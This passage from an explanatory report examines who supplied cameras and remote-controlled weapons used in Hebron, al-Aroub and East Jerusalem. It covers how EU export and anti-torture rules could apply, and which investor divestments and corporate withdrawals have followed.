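The evidence for the stronger accusation, that the company used the residents to develop or sell its product, is indirect. Who Profits says the Defense Ministry directed and paid for the development of the remote-controlled system. Mor told Globes that, early in the Gaza war, the ministry asked the company to help analyse difficult incidents, and that she watched video recorded through its sights. The company tried to improve the equipment "on the go". But no published document shows that it received recordings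 from Hebron or al-Aroub, or used either place to win a contract.

If the army can share footage with a supplier, as Mor describes, it is harder to argue that similar footage is too sensitive to give in confidence to an independent investigator of a shooting.

### The camera suppliers in East Jerusalem

Amnesty International could not identify Red Wolf's supplier, but in East Jerusalem it found cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and TKH Security, part of the Dutch group TKH. Researchers working with Amnesty mapped 37 Hikvision cameras in the Silwan neighbourhood. Amnesty was concerned that the police could connect such cameras to Mabat 2000, their camera network in the Old City. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* also describes the connection as suspected.

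Hikvision had not answered Amnesty's letter of February 2023 when Amnesty published its report. TKH Security's chief executive replied twice. He wrote that the company had more than 500 distributors and had done no business since 28 August 2019 with Mal-Tech, the Israeli distributor Amnesty had asked about. He also wrote that the company had no direct relationship with the Israeli security forces and no access to the cameras or their data.

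TKH Security answered whether it was still supplying Mal-Tech, but did not say what it had sold before or what checks it had made. Amnesty also asked why the relationship had ended and whether the company would promise not to sell face recognition, and received no answer. Having no access to the data is a fair reply to an accusation of spying, but under the Guiding Principles a company should also look at how customers use its products, even when it sells through a distributor.

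### Export licences

Israeli companies need the Defense Ministry's permission to market military equipment abroad and to export it. The same ministry buys Smart Shooter's Hopper and decides which foreign forces may have it. If Who Profits is right about the funding, the ministry also paid for the company's remote-controlled system. The ministry knows the weapon well, but it benefits when exports keep a supplier in business.

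Export controls do not affect the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub, because an Israeli company supplied them to the Israeli army. The controls could affect foreign parts or a sale by one of the company's subsidiaries. EU countries must refuse a military export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of the law of armed conflict. The EU's common military list includes weapon sights, gun-laying equipment and weapon control systems designed for military use. A weapon station like the Hopper would almost certainly need a licence under that entry, however automated it was. A launcher designed only for police might fall outside that entry, although national rules could still apply.

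The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to assess similar risks before exporting weapons. Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it.

### The EU's anti-torture rules

Equipment for police can fall under a separate law, Regulation 2019/125, which controls trade in goods that security forces could use for torture or other ill-treatment. It bans one list of goods, including spiked batons and electric-shock belts, and requires an export licence for a second list of goods that have a legitimate policing use. Authorities should refuse the licence if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a police force or prison might use the goods for ill-treatment.

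The second list, as the EU codified it in 2019, comes close to covering a tear-gas turret. It includes wall- or ceiling-mounted gas dispensers that guards trigger by remote control, and fixed or mountable equipment that spreads irritant chemicals over a wide area. A turret made for police use could fit the entry for mountable equipment. The list excludes gas equipment that is on the military list, so a turret made for an army would need an arms licence instead.

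The 2019 lists did not name launchers for sponge-tipped bullets. The European Commission can amend the lists, so an exporter would need to check the current version before relying on this. None of the 2019 entries depended on whether software tracked the target or timed the shot, so an exporter could add these functions without changing how the regulation classified the product.

### Investors and corporate withdrawals

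Investors had the clearest effect on TKH. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the Dutch fund manager ASN Impact Investors had given the company a year to adopt human rights checks or lose its investment. In its *Engagement rapportage Q2-2025* (2025), ASN reported that TKH had tightened its policy, drawing on the Guiding Principles, and had promised to put it into practice by the second quarter of 2026. ASN approved the company again and planned to ask about its progress that quarter. The result of that review is unclear. The new policy may prevent harmful sales in future, but it does not remove the cameras already installed in Silwan.

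Other investors sold their shares instead:

- KLP (2025), a Norwegian pension company, excluded the Israeli company NextVision in August 2025 because its cameras were in military drones used in Gaza. In *Decision to exclude Next Vision Stabilized Systems Ltd*, KLP linked the cameras to drones made by Elbit Systems, a major Israeli arms company.
- PME, a Dutch pension fund, left Motorola Solutions, a communications equipment company, and several other firms over possible human rights violations in the Palestinian territories, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Pension Funds Are Latest Investors to Cut Israel Risk* (2025).
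- AkademikerPension, a Danish fund, excluded Israeli state assets, including companies the government controls, as Reuters' *Danish pension fund drops Israeli investments over human rights concerns* (2025) reported.
- ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its shares in Palantir, an American data-analysis company that supplies the Israeli army. It had held €825 million in Palantir investments six months earlier, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility*.

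Of the four decisions, KLP's is the most relevant to remote-controlled weapons, because an operator depends on the drone's camera to choose a target, but none concerned a checkpoint turret. The Danish exclusion would cover Rafael, which makes the Roeh-Yoreh guns, but the government whose soldiers fire them owns Rafael, so a foreign fund has little influence over the company.

Smart Shooter became easier to pressure when it listed in Tel Aviv in March 2026. But its largest shareholder, the Israeli financial company Phoenix, kept its whole stake at the listing, and the share price had risen about 36% by mid-March. If a foreign fund sold its shares, another investor would probably buy them.

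There is no public evidence that any of these decisions changed how soldiers used a turret, a checkpoint camera or an armed drone. A company that provides a continuing service has more power. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli Defense Ministry unit after The Guardian reported that the army was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. That stopped one use of the company's technology, although the newspaper said the unit appeared to have already moved the data elsewhere. The maker of a turret could withhold software updates, spare parts and repairs, but the army might be able to keep firing the turret without them.
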